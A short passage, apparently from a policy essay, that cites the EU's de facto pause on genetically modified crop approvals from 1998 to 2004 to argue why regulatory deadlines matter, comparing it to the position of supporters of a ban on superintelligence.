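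The European Union's handling of genetically modified crops shows why such deadlines matter. The EU required approval for each new crop, and it approved none from 1998 to 2004 because a group of member states had said they would block approvals until there were stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The EU never passed a moratorium. Companies that had applied had to wait for a decision, much as supporters of a ban on superintelligence do now.
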